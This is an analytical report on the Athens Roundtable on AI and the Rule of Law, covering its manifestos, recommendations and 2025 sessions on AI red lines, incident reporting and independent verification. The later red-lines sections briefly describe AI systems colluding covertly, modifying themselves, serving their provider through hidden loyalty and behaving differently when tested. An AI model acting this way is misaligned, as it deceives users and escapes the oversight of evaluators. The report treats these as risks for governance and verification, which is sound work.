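# Outcome statements and recommendations of The Athens Roundtable on AI and the Rule of Law

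## What the Roundtable publishes and what standing its recommendations have

The Athens Roundtable on AI and the Rule of Law is a yearly international meeting on how law and government should deal with artificial intelligence. The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, and ELONtech, a European observatory of law and technology, founded it in 2019 under the patronage of the Greek presidency, according to its 2022 programme. Government officials, judges, company staff, academics and campaigners attend. Its partners include the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies that develops common policy standards, and UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. The meeting cannot make rules, but it produces written advice, mainly for governments and AI companies. The influence of that advice depends partly on who endorses it.

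Just over 80 people met in Athens for the first edition, which had a narrow subject, the trustworthiness of AI tools for legal work (Bloomberg Law, *Trustworthiness of AI in Law Debated at International Roundtable*, 2019). *AI and the rule of law*, a participant's account from the Jain Family Institute, describes the goal as finding ways to put ethical standards for such tools into practice. The European Parliament's science and technology panel, STOA, co-hosted the second edition. STOA (2021) presented the problem as one of standards and certificates, because judges, lawyers and citizens need to know when to trust an AI system. The Council of Europe (2021) announced the third edition as an online dialogue on international AI policy, technical standards and benchmarks.

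From 2022, the Roundtable dealt with AI law in general. That year's programme focused on enforcement, and the 2023 edition covered foundation models, the large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. The Elliott School of George Washington University was among more than a dozen co-sponsors in 2023. Infocom (2024), a Greek news outlet, reported on the sixth edition from the OECD's headquarters in Paris, and *A collective effort for accountability in AI governance* (Iliadis, 2024) announced its theme. By 2025, The Future Society was the only named organiser, with the OECD and UNESCO as partners.

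| Edition | Date | Place | Theme | Outcome document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 21–22 September 2019 | Athens | Trustworthy AI in legal settings | |
| Second | 16–17 November 2020 | | AI in courts and regulatory bodies | Article by a co-host, STOA |
| Third | 6–7 December 2021 | Online | AI policy, standards and benchmarks | |
| Fourth | 1–2 December 2022 | European Parliament, Brussels, and online | Implementing and enforcing AI rules | Takeaways post |
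| Fifth | 30 November–1 December 2023 | George Washington University, Washington, D.C. | Foundation models and generative AI | Highlights with eight recommendations |
| Sixth | December 2024 | OECD headquarters, Paris | Accountability in AI governance | |
| Seventh | 4 December 2025 | Royal United Services Institute, London | "Facing the Stakes of AI Together" | Synthesis report and two session reports |

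An empty cell marks a lack of evidence, so a text may still exist. The gap for the sixth edition is noticeable because *Niki Iliadis*, The Future Society's staff page for the person who oversees the Roundtable, lists texts from the fourth, fifth and seventh editions but none from the sixth. A web search and a news search in early December 2026 found no eighth edition. Every edition since 2020 has fallen between mid-November and mid-December, so the series may have paused or may just be late.

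### Kinds of outcome document

An outcome document is any text published after an edition of the Roundtable that reports its conclusions or recommendations. No source shows delegates negotiating or signing one, which distinguishes these texts from the declarations that governments issue at summits.

The shortest documents are the posts published on The Future Society's website after the 2022 and 2023 editions. Both give takeaways, and the 2023 post also lists eight recommendations. The 2025 edition produced more documents. A synthesis report covers the whole day, and The Future Society's *Facing the Stakes of AI Together* (2026) condenses it to a few broad claims, such as that existing international forums should be strengthened and that countries share an interest in common reporting of AI incidents. Two other reports each cover one closed session. They are far more specific about who should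 act (legislators, regulators, companies, sometimes the public) and what each should do, and they contain most of the Roundtable's detailed requests from 2025.

Working-group texts have a different standing. The Transatlantic Reflection Group, made up of scientists and other stakeholders from Europe and North America, wrote manifestos in 2021 and 2022. The Roundtable supported this work, counted the second manifesto among its working groups' products and gave it a slot in the 2022 programme. But the group's *In Defence of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (2021) opens in the name of its own authors and invites readers to sign, so a reader can find out who supports it. The 2025 session reports are much more detailed but don't list supporters.

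### How The Future Society compiled the 2025 session reports

In the forewords to its *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* (2026) and *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, The Future Society, which organises the Roundtable, traces the meeting's agenda to its research, advocacy and coalition-building during 2025 and to two earlier events. The first was the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an appeal to governments to prohibit certain uses and behaviours of AI, which The Future Society co-presented at the UN General Assembly in September. The second was a workshop on AI incidents, meaning events in which AI systems cause harm, which it ran with OECD experts in Paris on 14 November.

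On the day, panels took up the morning and two closed sessions took up the afternoon. The session on red lines had 76 participants from 16 countries, and the session on incidents had 36 from 12, so at most 112 of the roughly 140 attendees took part in either. The Future Society calls them "curated groups" but does not name them or give its criteria for choosing them. Both sessions included staff of the OECD and UNESCO, of leading AI companies, and of national AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. In the red-lines session, small groups with facilitators identified risks that they thought nobody should ever permit. They then considered whether a prohibition could work, given the politics, the difficulty of measurement and the need for a clear definition. The tasks in the incidents session were to map gaps in monitoring and reporting, identify obstacles to better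 preparation, and develop recommendations for different groups.

Participants spoke under the Chatham House Rule, which allows them to repeat what they heard but not to identify the speaker. The Future Society's team transcribed the discussions, anonymised the transcripts and analysed them with deliberAIde, a software platform. The Future Society published the results in February 2026, with the recommendations under thematic headings.

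The Future Society does not explain how the platform sorted or weighted what people said, or whether participants saw a draft. It also added material of its own. The red-lines report mentions a European Commission investigation into sexualised deepfakes that the Commission announced in 2026, after the meeting. The two reports contain nearly the same passage on monitoring AI systems after release, including a call for "periodic third-party 'health checks'". Both groups may well have raised the idea, but two separate conversations would not produce matching sentences. The staff chose the wording of the recommendations, so participants did not necessarily approve any particular phrase.

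### "Notable support" and "strong consensus"

The main limitation, which The Future Society acknowledges, is that its recommendations on incidents are not a consensus but ideas that "gathered notable support" in discussion. The red-lines report has almost the same caveat, except that it describes its proposals as not representing "full consensus". Such disclaimers are common in this kind of writing. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Council of Councils Fifteenth Annual Conference* (2026), which reports on a meeting of policy experts in Washington, similarly attributes its policy prescriptions to individual participants.

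Stronger language often follows, which is less ordinary. Later in the red-lines report, The Future Society finds "strong consensus among participants" for mandatory testing of models by independent outsiders before release, and for technical schemes that would make a developer's disclosures tamper-proof. It adds that participants "broadly agreed" that working step by step through existing coalitions and laws is more practical than waiting for a treaty. It was also "widely agreed" that durable enforcement can come only after governments have set red lines and some basic commitments.

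These statements do not strictly contradict the caveat, which applies to the section of the report that lists the red lines by domain. The claims of agreement come later, in passages on next steps. The 76 people could have disagreed about individual prohibitions and still agreed that outsiders should test models. But nobody can check whether they did, because The Future Society reports no vote, show of hands or count of the discussion groups that backed a proposal, and it does not define "notable", "broad" or "strong". "Notable support" could describe an idea that nearly everyone favoured, or one that a single table liked very much and the others never discussed.

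The extent of dissent is just as hard to judge. The report on incidents describes disagreements, but without names or numbers. One concerns whether companies should have to prepare for harms that have not yet happened. Supporters pointed out that some harms are irreversible, while opponents considered such duties burdensome and speculative. Although the question is labeled contested in the heading, the report recommends that lawmakers require leading AI companies to identify and document plausible incidents both before and after release, which is largely what supporters wanted. That may be the better policy, but the writers chose it when participants had left the question open, and opponents had no way to attach a note of dissent.

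### The organiser as campaigner and reporter

The Future Society has a position of its own on the matters it reports. It co-launched the Global Call in September 2025, built the December session on that campaign, chose the participants, asked them which AI risks nobody should ever permit, and wrote the summary. People who had accepted an invitation to discuss that question were unlikely to answer that there were none. At least one organisation in London had already signed the Global Call. In a short note, *The Athens Roundtable*, it describes itself as a signatory and says it stressed the need for binding rules at the meeting. It is not known how many others had signed.

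The two roles mix most visibly in the closing chapter, which is nearly identical in both session reports. There The Future Society moves from reporting what participants thought to stating what "we believe", and concludes from the discussions that there is a "growing global consensus" that some AI uses and behaviours are incompatible with human safety and democratic values. A few dozen selected people at one London meeting cannot establish a global consensus, however senior they are. Their discussion is better evidence of which dangers worry specialists and which practical objections they expect to face.

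Norman and Hammond of the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on how AI systems interact, described both closed sessions in *Cooperative AI at the Athens Roundtable 2025* (2025), five days after the event. Their description of the topics matches the official one, which is some evidence that the official reports are accurate in outline. They also write that their foundation argued in both sessions that monitoring must cover groups of interacting AI agents, since several agents can cause harm together through steps that look harmless individually. The red-lines report discusses secret collusion between AI systems, but neither report recommends monitoring groups of agents. Perhaps the idea found little support in the sessions or was cut during editing.

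The foundation is a friendly witness, having hosted the speakers' reception the evening before.

### What the format is good for

The documents still have some value, and there are reasons for working this way. The Chatham House Rule lets officials from safety institutes and employees of AI companies criticise current policy, which they can rarely do on the record, and try out ideas without committing their employers to them. The organisers make this argument in *Facing the stakes of AI together* (2025), an announcement on the OECD's AI policy website, where they promise "candid dialogue" among people who seldom get to talk to each other. The Cooperative AI Foundation likewise valued the presence of diplomats and lawyers alongside AI researchers.

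A consensus statement is firmer evidence of agreement than the Roundtable's reports, but it can contain only what the whole group will accept. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) describes how a group of experts agreed that year on three proposals for dealing with catastrophic AI risks, including international agreements on emergency preparedness. The Roundtable's reports can go into more detail and can include proposals that some participants would have refused to sign. This makes them useful to a government looking for options, but a poor guide to what governments or companies have accepted.

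The Roundtable also has official connections. The 2025 edition was a formal pre-summit event of the AI Impact Summit, which India hosted in February 2026, and its speakers included a UN under-secretary-general and an adviser from the European Commission's AI Office. These connections bring a text to officials' attention but do not amount to endorsement. The OECD published the announcement on its website with a disclaimer that the opinions expressed there were the authors' and not necessarily the OECD's.

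### How to judge influence

The resemblance between a Roundtable recommendation and a later law does not show that the recommendation led to the law. Many organisations ask for the same things at the same time, and legislators have their own reasons for acting.

The Roundtable may also take ideas from lawmaking that is already under way. In the report on incidents, The Future Society draws on existing rules, including the European Union's AI Act and SB 53, a California law on the safety of advanced models. It recommends national databases of AI incidents and cites India's announcement of one. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an organisation that co-sponsored SB 53, spoke at the London meeting.

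A government that took an idea from The Future Society may not have found it in an outcome document. The organisation pursues the same aims through other channels, and its list of publications, *Research and Insights*, includes a separate 2026 report with recommendations on managing AI incidents across borders. Good evidence of influence would be a legislator or official who cites the Roundtable, a draft that adopts distinctive wording from one of its reports, or a participant who testifies that the discussion changed a decision.

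## Enforcing the law and binding the makers of general-purpose AI: the recommendations up to 2024

The first edition was mostly about the quality of legal software. Law firms in 2019 were adopting AI tools to streamline their work and save money. Bloomberg Law reported that participants debated how to ensure that these tools work as intended and that their users are competent. A program that searches a company's emails for evidence may find most of what matters and still mislead a lawyer who does not know how much it misses. According to the Jain Family Institute, participants also looked for common ground among existing ethical principles and discussed how to educate judges, lawyers and law students. Such standards and training depend largely on the legal profession's willingness to adopt them.

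The Responsible AI Institute's *AI Regulation Must be a Global Effort That's Values-driven, Risk-based, and Evidence-informed* describes a patchwork of rules, including bans on facial recognition in San Francisco and Portland and an Illinois law on AI in video interviews. The writer, who took part in the second edition of the roundtable in 2020, wondered how likely a single global framework was, given how much moral judgements differ between cultures.

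### The 2021 manifesto: who should make the law

The Transatlantic Reflection Group, whose two manifestos the Roundtable supported, made a much fuller case for binding law. Nemitz (2022), in *Democracy through law*, traces the group to his conversation with Konstantinos Karachalios, an engineer who directed standardisation at the IEEE, a professional association that writes technical standards. Paul Nemitz was a senior official in the European Commission's justice department, and the third founder, Nicolas Economou, was the Roundtable's principal coordinator. The group included lawyers and standards experts from the start, which may explain why both manifestos give standards a role.

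The Transatlantic Reflection Group's *A Manifesto in Defense of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (2021), which had thirteen contributors, argued that a few technology companies had used their economic power to avoid independent oversight, and called them "private corporate hegemons". Governments want to limit these companies' power but also want the economic benefits of their products, and the companies release products faster than governments can write rules. The group concluded that small legal adjustments would not be enough.

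Its first principle was that elected legislatures, not companies, must decide how to govern AI. Legislatures can do this only if they understand the technology, but they often rely on companies for information that may be incomplete or false. The group therefore wanted governments to build their own capacity to assess technology and publish the results. It also wanted to strengthen bodies that can check corporate power, including regulators, unions, universities and the press.

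The manifesto ends with seventeen demands, addressed to American and European leaders, on competition and tax, data, fundamental rights, independence and human agency, and security. Several are about enforcement:

- Supervisory authorities should have the mandate, skills and resources to oversee AI in their own fields.
- They should have access to the algorithms and databases of companies and governments, and neither corporate nor official secrecy should prevent it.
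- Legislators should limit companies' ability to escape liability for their AI systems. (The EU later proposed a directive on AI liability, then withdrew it.)
- Regular, open benchmarks should show how far AI systems comply with values such as transparency, human dignity and meaningful human control.

Other demands go well beyond enforcement, such as taxing digital companies where they make their profits and adopting a treaty on autonomous decision-making systems, especially military ones. The wording is often loose. Under the first demand, for example, a government could "review" its competition rules and leave them mostly unchanged.

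The group's most consequential recommendation was to write technology-neutral laws, which state values and principles in open language and avoid naming particular technologies. The details would come from delegated legislation (rules that an official body makes under powers granted by a legislature), transparent standard-setting and enforcement bodies. Authorities can then reinterpret the law as technology changes. The group pointed out that legislators cannot be expected to amend laws as often as programmers change code.

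The drawback of this approach is that it moves many hard decisions out of parliament. A law can require an AI system to be robust, but whoever writes the standard decides how many failures are acceptable. Standards committees need engineers, many of whom work for large technology companies, so the firms whose influence the group wanted to reduce could end up deciding the details. The proposed safeguards are transparency, independent experts and better-equipped authorities. These could work, but they need public money, and the manifesto doesn't specify how much.

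By September 2022 the signatories included two members of the British House of Lords and judges from Peru and El Salvador. Signatories agreed to the "general gist" of the text, not to all of its wording, and the contributors took part in a personal capacity. The signatures are good evidence of support for the primacy of democratic law, but weaker evidence of support for any one of the seventeen demands.

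### The 2022 manifesto: how to enforce it

The group's second manifesto moved from the design of law to its enforcement. Carnegie Council's *A Manifesto on Enforcing Law in the Age of "Artificial Intelligence"* (2022), an announcement of the text, describes seven virtual meetings between June and September 2022, several rounds of written redrafting, and a final consensus at meetings on 8 and 9 October. The group presented the result in Rome the next day. The host's announcement, John Cabot University's *A Manifesto on Enforcing Law in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), lists the ten recommendations, which in substance are:

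1. Carry out international agreements on AI and turn them into national laws and standards.
2. Create new laws and governance mechanisms for AI.
3. Prohibit deployments of AI that violate fundamental human rights, in clear terms, and enforce the prohibitions.
4. Support coordinated work on technical standards, benchmarks and certificates of compliance.
5. Build the capacity of institutions to enforce the law.
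6. Put the public interest ahead of companies' claims to intellectual property.
7. Set up a transatlantic observatory for reporting AI incidents, to help hold developers and deployers accountable.
8. Enable academia, civil society and the public to take a meaningful part in oversight and enforcement.
9. Invest in trustworthy AI tools that help authorities enforce regulatory law.
10. Punish companies, and their executives, that break the law or use AI to undermine the rule of law.

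Most of these recommendations are for governments and legislatures to carry out. The third, sixth and tenth would lead to binding rules if a legislature adopted them. The fourth and ninth mainly concern investment and coordination. The sixth also takes up the 2021 demand for access, since a regulator that must respect every trade secrecy claim may never see how a system works.

The journal version of *A Manifesto on Enforcing Law in the Age of 'Artificial Intelligence'* (Cohen, Curtis, Economou and colleagues, 2023) calls the role of standards and compliance practices "important and complementary". The 2021 manifesto helps to explain why they complement law and do not replace it. Standards fill in the details of principles set by law. Suppose a legislature forbids hiring software to discriminate. A standard can define the tests that the software must pass, and a certificate can record that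 it passed them. If the vendor refuses to run the tests, or sells the software after failing them, the standard has no further use, and someone with legal authority has to demand access, stop the sale or impose a fine. But an authority with strong powers and no agreed test will struggle to prove that the vendor broke the law.

Cohen and colleagues also give a reason for acting before harm occurs. AI systems are often opaque and can be used to get around human decision-making, which threatens fair decisions and democratic accountability. They conclude that when, where and how to deploy such systems must be considered carefully. This is more cautious than relying on courts to compensate people afterwards, and consistent with the recommendation for outright prohibitions.

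The fourth edition of the Roundtable gave the manifesto a large audience. The European Commission's invitation, *The Athens Roundtable on AI and the Rule of Law* (2022), announced a four-hour dialogue at the European Parliament on 1 December, with enforcement and compliance among its topics. The Future Society's *Fourth Edition of The Athens Roundtable Program* (2022) outlined plans to discuss how legal, normative and compliance measures could work together in practice. The Future Society's takeaways from the meeting also centre on implementing and enforcing AI governance.

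Three of the manifesto's contributors worked for The Future Society, including Niki Iliadis and the organization's president, Nicolas Miailhe, so the agreement between the manifesto and the meeting is not independent confirmation of either.

### The 2023 edition and the makers of general-purpose AI

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, the day before the Brussels meeting opened. None of the ten recommendations mentions general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks and that other companies can build into their products. Such models complicate enforcement. A law on hiring software can bind the vendor who sells it and the employer who uses it, but the cause of a failure may lie in a model that a third company trained without hiring in mind. The vendor may be unable to inspect or repair that model. To address the cause, regulators have to place duties on the model's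 maker.

This was the subject of the fifth edition, held at George Washington University exactly a year after ChatGPT's release. The university's event page, *The Athens Roundtable on AI and the Rule of Law* (2023), mentions safety and security, the spread of generative AI through consumer products, and the growing power of large technology companies. Homo Digitalis (2023), a Greek digital rights organisation that co-hosted the event, added measurement and evaluation, regulatory compliance and law enforcement, which carried over much of the 2022 agenda. The speakers advertised in Newswire's *The Fifth Edition of The Athens Roundtable to Take Place in Washington* (2023) included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Dragoș Tudorache, a lead European Parliament negotiator on the EU's AI Act. Negotiators reached a political agreement on the Act about a week after the meeting.

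The Future Society published highlights of the roundtable as *Towards Effective Governance of Foundation Models and Generative AI*, with eight key recommendations that it said "emerged from discussions". The speeches don't show that any particular speaker endorsed these recommendations, but they do show what several American legislators thought the law should do. Five members of Congress took part, according to GW Today's *Athens Roundtable on AI and Rule of Law Spotlights Ethical, Legislative Issues* (2023), and the proposals described there differ in whom they would bind.

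Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii had introduced legislation to label AI-generated content. A labelling requirement can help readers and viewers without changing how a company trains or tests its model. Schatz had also proposed to empower a federal commission to develop a regulatory structure for AI. GW Today compares this with the Communications Act, which did the same for radio and television in the 1930s. The commission could regulate the makers of general-purpose models directly. The proposal resembles the design of the 2021 manifesto, in which the legislature sets principles and a specialised body supplies the details. How strictly the commission bound anyone would depend on the powers Congress gave it and the rules it wrote.

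Senator Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota had joined one Democrat and two Republicans in proposing a ban on using AI to generate deceptive content that influences federal elections. The ban is of the sort requested in the 2022 manifesto, but it is narrow, because it targets the use of AI in campaigns and barely addresses what the company behind the model should do before releasing it. Klobuchar stressed that both parties were worried about misinformation and fraud.

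Of these proposals, only the commission offered much on the question the edition was meant to address. The Future Society had gone further that year. In a response to the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration, it stressed scrutiny of the design and development of general-purpose systems. It also encouraged third-party audits, ways for affected people to contest decisions, and an approach that covers all sectors. It proposed security standards, methods of measurement and an industry-wide code of conduct to the White House science office. These positions were the organiser's and are not evidence of what participants in Washington recommended. The measures also vary in strength, since a company can leave a voluntary code when it becomes inconvenient.

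### The objection that early rules burden innovation

The usual objection is that early rules slow down useful technology. Legislators may misjudge which risks matter, companies spend money on compliance instead of research, and small firms suffer most because they have the fewest lawyers. GW Today reports no speech making this argument, although people from Google and other companies spoke. It does report several replies to it.

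Schatz argued that basic, lasting principles would help companies innovate responsibly while protecting consumers. A firm that knows the rules can plan for them. In 2021, the Transatlantic Reflection Group had similarly called a stable legal environment crucial for accountability and certainty. This argument is more persuasive for clear rules than for the open-ended laws the group also favoured, because a company that must meet a general principle may wait years for a standard that explains how. Legislators usually have to trade some flexibility for predictability, or the reverse, though both are desirable.

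Senator Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut said that Congress had a chance to protect privacy and stop social media companies from amassing power, but failed to act. The lesson is that waiting also does harm, which is easy to overlook because it comes later and falls on the public. This example does not show that any particular AI law would have good effects, and a hasty law could even entrench the largest companies if smaller ones could not afford to comply.

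The 2021 manifesto answers that last worry better. The group accepted that laws may place heavier duties on large and powerful companies. It also wanted competition authorities to stop dominant firms from buying up emerging rivals, a threat to innovation that light regulation does nothing to prevent. Finally, it rejected the idea that future growth could justify eroding democratic norms and fundamental rights today. This last argument will probably not settle the matter for readers who expect enormous benefits from AI, since they will want to see the harms weighed against those benefits.

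### The 2024 edition and the consultation for the Paris summit

The sixth edition, on accountability, was an official event leading up to France's AI Action Summit of February 2025. More than 100 people took part, according to the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), which sent a representative. Part of their task was to propose concrete objectives and deliverables for the summit. ECNL was concerned with the whole life of an AI system, from design and procurement to decommissioning, and cited a recently annulled election in Europe as an example of what can go wrong.

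The Greek digital minister, Dimitris Papastergiou, said it was vital that the power of AI be spread among everyone and not concentrated in a few hands, Infocom reported. Concentrated power had been the central complaint of the 2021 manifesto and was also on the Washington agenda. Few concerns recur so consistently across these editions, but the minister's statement gave only a broad aim and did not propose a law or an institution to achieve it.

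The Future Society and its French partners also ran a global consultation, and intended to present the results as part of the intergovernmental summit and use them to inform its planning. This gave the Roundtable a way to advise the summit's organisers, though they did not have to follow the advice.

Separately, The Future Society lists a survey in which 44 civil society organisations, including research institutes, think tanks and advocacy groups, ranked ten possible mechanisms for governing AI. Its description of the survey does not mention the consultation, so it is unclear whether the survey was part of it. Unlike the 2025 session reports, the survey includes the number of respondents. None were companies or governments, so the ranking can show what campaigners and researchers would prioritise, but not what those who would have to comply would accept.

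### EU duties for general-purpose AI in late 2026

The European Union has gone furthest in turning requests like these into law. Its statutes on data protection, online platforms, digital competition and AI cover the subjects of the 2021 manifesto. *Enforcement in an age of accelerated innovation*, from the Centre for Future Generations, describes these statutes together as a strong legal basis. Only the AI Act places duties directly on the makers of general-purpose models.

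Under the timetable in the Act as adopted in 2024, those duties began to apply on 2 August 2025. Makers must keep technical documentation, give information to the companies that build on their models, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. The makers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, must also test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack. Under the same timetable, the European Commission can fine makers from 2 August 2026, by up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Makers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to bring them into compliance.

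A voluntary code of practice gives companies one way to show that they meet these duties. The duties in the Act still apply to companies that don't sign it.

The Act and the code require the makers of the most advanced models to meet the "state of the art" in safety and security, as The Future Society notes in introducing a policy memo on the phrase. This wording is technology-neutral, much as the 2021 manifesto recommended. The requirement can become stricter as methods improve, without a new vote in parliament, but someone has to decide what the state of the art is at any given time. The Future Society's memo proposes treating it as a continuing process that a wide community of experts moves forward. Letting each company judge by its own practice would be simpler to run, but companies would then set their own standard.

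## Red lines and independent verification: the 2025 recommendations on unacceptable risks

Under EU rules, a company can sell a powerful model as long as it manages the risks. A red line instead forbids something outright, because no precaution would make the harm acceptable. One of the two closed sessions in London in December 2025 discussed where to draw such lines.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, the campaign on which that session built, asks governments to agree on international prohibitions, with working enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 200 people signed at the launch, according to Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* (2025), and the campaign now lists over 300 prominent individuals and 90 organisations. Signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Anthropic's chief information security officer and the Chinese AI company Z.ai, so support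 extends well into the industry. But the short text they signed supports red lines only in general. The organisers, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, endorse no particular red line and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats. The London session tried to supply some of the missing specifics.

### Uses, capabilities and behaviours

The Global Call divides its examples into uses and behaviours. A ban on a use binds whoever operates the system, so an army, for example, could not let AI decide to launch nuclear weapons. The campaign defines behaviours as what AI systems "can do", which mixes capabilities with behaviours. A capability is something a model could do, even if it never does, such as giving real help to someone developing a biological weapon. A behaviour is something it does in operation, such as encouraging a user to self-harm.

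The difference matters for enforcement because testers can look for a capability before release but can only sample behaviour, which depends on millions of later conversations. They can learn almost nothing from these tests about how a police force will use the model.

The Future Society groups the session's proposals into seven domains. The prohibitions below attracted support in the discussion but are not a consensus.

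| Domain | Main prohibitions discussed | Target | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation, psychological exploitation and children's safety | Encouraging self-harm or violence; releasing models that can generate child sexual abuse material; "superhuman persuasion" | Behaviours and capabilities | Proving that an AI system caused a psychological harm |
| Loss of control | Self-modification in real time; direct access to large financial and computing resources; covert coordination | Behaviours and uses | Improvement is continuous, so any limit looks arbitrary |
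| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Output that helps someone develop such a weapon | Behaviours | Rivalry between the United States and China |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | Deploying models capable of covert communication; giving unaudited models access to sensitive data | Capabilities and uses | None listed |
| Control of critical infrastructure | AI acting on power, water or financial systems without human approval | Uses | Governments' fear of the economic cost of slow adoption |
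| Autonomous weapons and military escalation | Attacking people without meaningful human control; autonomous nuclear launch | Uses and capabilities | Military rivalry, and the difficulty of checking human control |
| Human rights and justice | AI-decided criminal sentences; political surveillance; decisions that people cannot contest | Uses | Trade secrecy |

Although participants worried about AI that plans attacks and finds unknown software flaws faster than defenders can repair them, neither of the proposed cyber red lines forbids such systems. The Global Call comes closer with its proposed ban on the uncontrolled release of AI agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure. A wider ban would hurt defenders, who need the same skill to find and fix flaws.

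The loss-of-control proposals, by contrast, are too broad, because they include a ban on "online learning", in which a system keeps learning from new data while in use. Some ordinary spam filters do this. Legislators would have to limit the ban to very capable models, but participants saw no obvious place to draw that line, since companies already use AI to improve AI.

The proposals for infrastructure and weapons rely on a person to approve what the AI suggests. Participants pointed out that, in the military case, an inspector will struggle to tell whether that person made a real decision or approved the suggestion without considering it. The same doubt applies to a grid operator who approves hundreds of recommendations in a shift. The ban on AI-decided criminal sentences is probably the easiest to enforce, because courts already record who made a decision and usually allow appeals.

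Participants disagreed most clearly about AI for children. The Future Society recommends that AI products for children meet standards about as strict as those for medicines, including an assessment of their effect on children's rights before release. Some participants wanted strict bans. Others warned that broad bans would restrict children's freedom of expression and keep them from learning to live with AI. Companies might also withdraw their services from countries with strict rules.

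### A hard case: "superhuman persuasion"

The London proposal would prohibit deploying AI with "superhuman persuasion" abilities based on profiling its users. A company could not release a system with a demonstrated ability to shift beliefs, or induce romantic attachment, on a scale that threatened the autonomy of a large proportion of users. The Global Call's version is narrower. It applies only if a system persuades better than human experts and someone uses it to manipulate large populations, so a company could release the model, and the breach would begin with the first manipulative campaign.

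To find out whether a system has crossed the line, The Future Society suggests uplift studies, which compare people working alone, people with AI assistance, and AI working alone. In an invented example, researchers randomly divide 400 opponents of a local tax into four groups of 100. In the group that talks about something unrelated, 4 people change their minds. In the other groups, 10 do after talking to a professional campaigner, 16 after talking to a campaigner with AI assistance, and 18 after talking to the AI alone. Subtracting the 4 who would have changed their minds anyway gives an effect of 6 percentage points for the campaigner alone and 14 for the AI alone, more than twice as large.

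Even this result could be due to chance. If the AI and the campaigner were equally persuasive, groups of this size would still show such a gap about one time in ten, so a regulator would want much larger groups. The regulator would also have to decide whether the AI must outperform an average campaigner or the best one, and whether a changed mind counts if it changes back a month later. An AI with an effect of only 2 points would look harmless in this test, but it would change 20,000 minds in conversations with a million people, while a campaigner with an effect of 6 points who met 2,000 voters would change 120.

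The study also cannot distinguish manipulation from good argument. A chatbot that persuades people to accept a vaccine by answering their questions accurately might score higher than one that lies. Participants partly addressed this problem by treating hidden loyalty, when a system covertly serves its provider instead of its user, as a key mark of unacceptable persuasion. But an experiment that counts changed minds cannot detect hidden loyalty. Investigators would have to examine how the provider trained and instructed the system.

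Several participants objected to waiting for quantified proof. Psychological effects vary between people and often appear late, so requiring numbers could mean that nobody ever acts. This concern is fair, but a ban with no threshold leaves companies unsure what is prohibited. A law against hidden loyalty would probably be more workable than a limit on persuasiveness.

### The argument for compulsory outside evaluation

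The Future Society reported strong agreement on compulsory evaluation before release. The case for it starts from the claim that a ban is merely symbolic if nobody can check compliance. Arms control offers some support for this claim. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after joining it. The Chemical Weapons Convention has an inspectorate that has overseen the destruction of all declared stockpiles, as the Global Call points out. Unverified bans still have some value because they give officials and employees a reason to refuse to violate them, but they work worst against those most determined to break them.

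The recommendations are also based on the premise that companies' own reports are not a sufficient check. A developer that discovers a forbidden capability a week before launch has a strong reason to choose a definition that excludes it. An article in Fortune (2026) draws a comparison with accounting, where public companies do not decide whether their own financial statements deserve a clean audit.

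Participants also supported cryptographic commitments, in which a developer publishes a digital fingerprint of its records about a model. If the developer later alters the records, they no longer match the fingerprint. The method cannot detect records that were false from the start.

Participants concluded from these premises that outside evaluation should be compulsory. That conclusion also depends on outside evaluators being able to find what a company has missed or hidden. Participants admitted that evaluators may not be able to, because a model can behave differently when tested. Evaluation may also come too late to prevent a loss of control, since a company may use a dangerous model internally long before releasing it. For this period of internal use, participants discussed compulsory disclosure of large computing jobs and logs kept by the firms that supply the computing power.

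### A market of licensed verifiers

The Future Society describes one way to organise the checks. A government sets the safety outcomes it wants and the level of risk it will accept. It then licenses private bodies, called independent verification organisations, which devise technical criteria for those outcomes and check models against them. A model that passes receives a seal of approval. Failure has consequences, which could include the loss of an operating licence. For example, a government might decide that a model must not give a novice material help with a biological weapon. The verifiers would work out how to test for this and could change the tests as models change. The precedent is UL Solutions, a company that certifies product safety.

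The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed the idea under the name "regulatory markets", according to AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. Fathom, a nonprofit, has turned a related version into model legislation. Supporters argue that agencies understand AI models less well than the companies that build them and that fixed rules soon go out of date.

In Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, companies opt in to verification to earn public trust and legal clarity. The London participants wanted compulsory evaluation. The difference matters because the most reckless company can decline a voluntary seal. The Future Society blurs this difference by describing both a seal that attracts companies and a licence they can lose. A developer can lose an operating licence only if the law requires one, and requiring a licence is a much bigger step than creating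 a certificate.

American states have so far taken the milder approach. Connecticut enacted a voluntary pilot with up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help a company in court but not fully shield it. Virginia ordered a study. A California bill that would have protected certified developers from lawsuits failed. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, is stricter and would require the largest developers to retain licensed verifiers that report to federal overseers. Fathom backed the California bill and welcomed the other three measures, so it is more likely to have influenced them than the London meeting is.

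The main weakness of these schemes, as AI Frontiers points out, is that developers would typically choose and pay their own verifiers. A verifier that often rules against its customers may soon lose them. The Future Society acknowledges the risk that companies will capture their overseers and proposes continuing oversight and auditability, which is sensible but vague. A government could withdraw a lenient verifier's licence, but it would need enough expertise to notice the leniency, and this model exists largely because governments lack that expertise.

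AI Frontiers proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance, so that an insurer that misjudged a risk would lose its own money. This works better for ordinary harms than for a catastrophe whose losses exceed the insurer's capital. Having the government assign the verifiers would be a simpler remedy.

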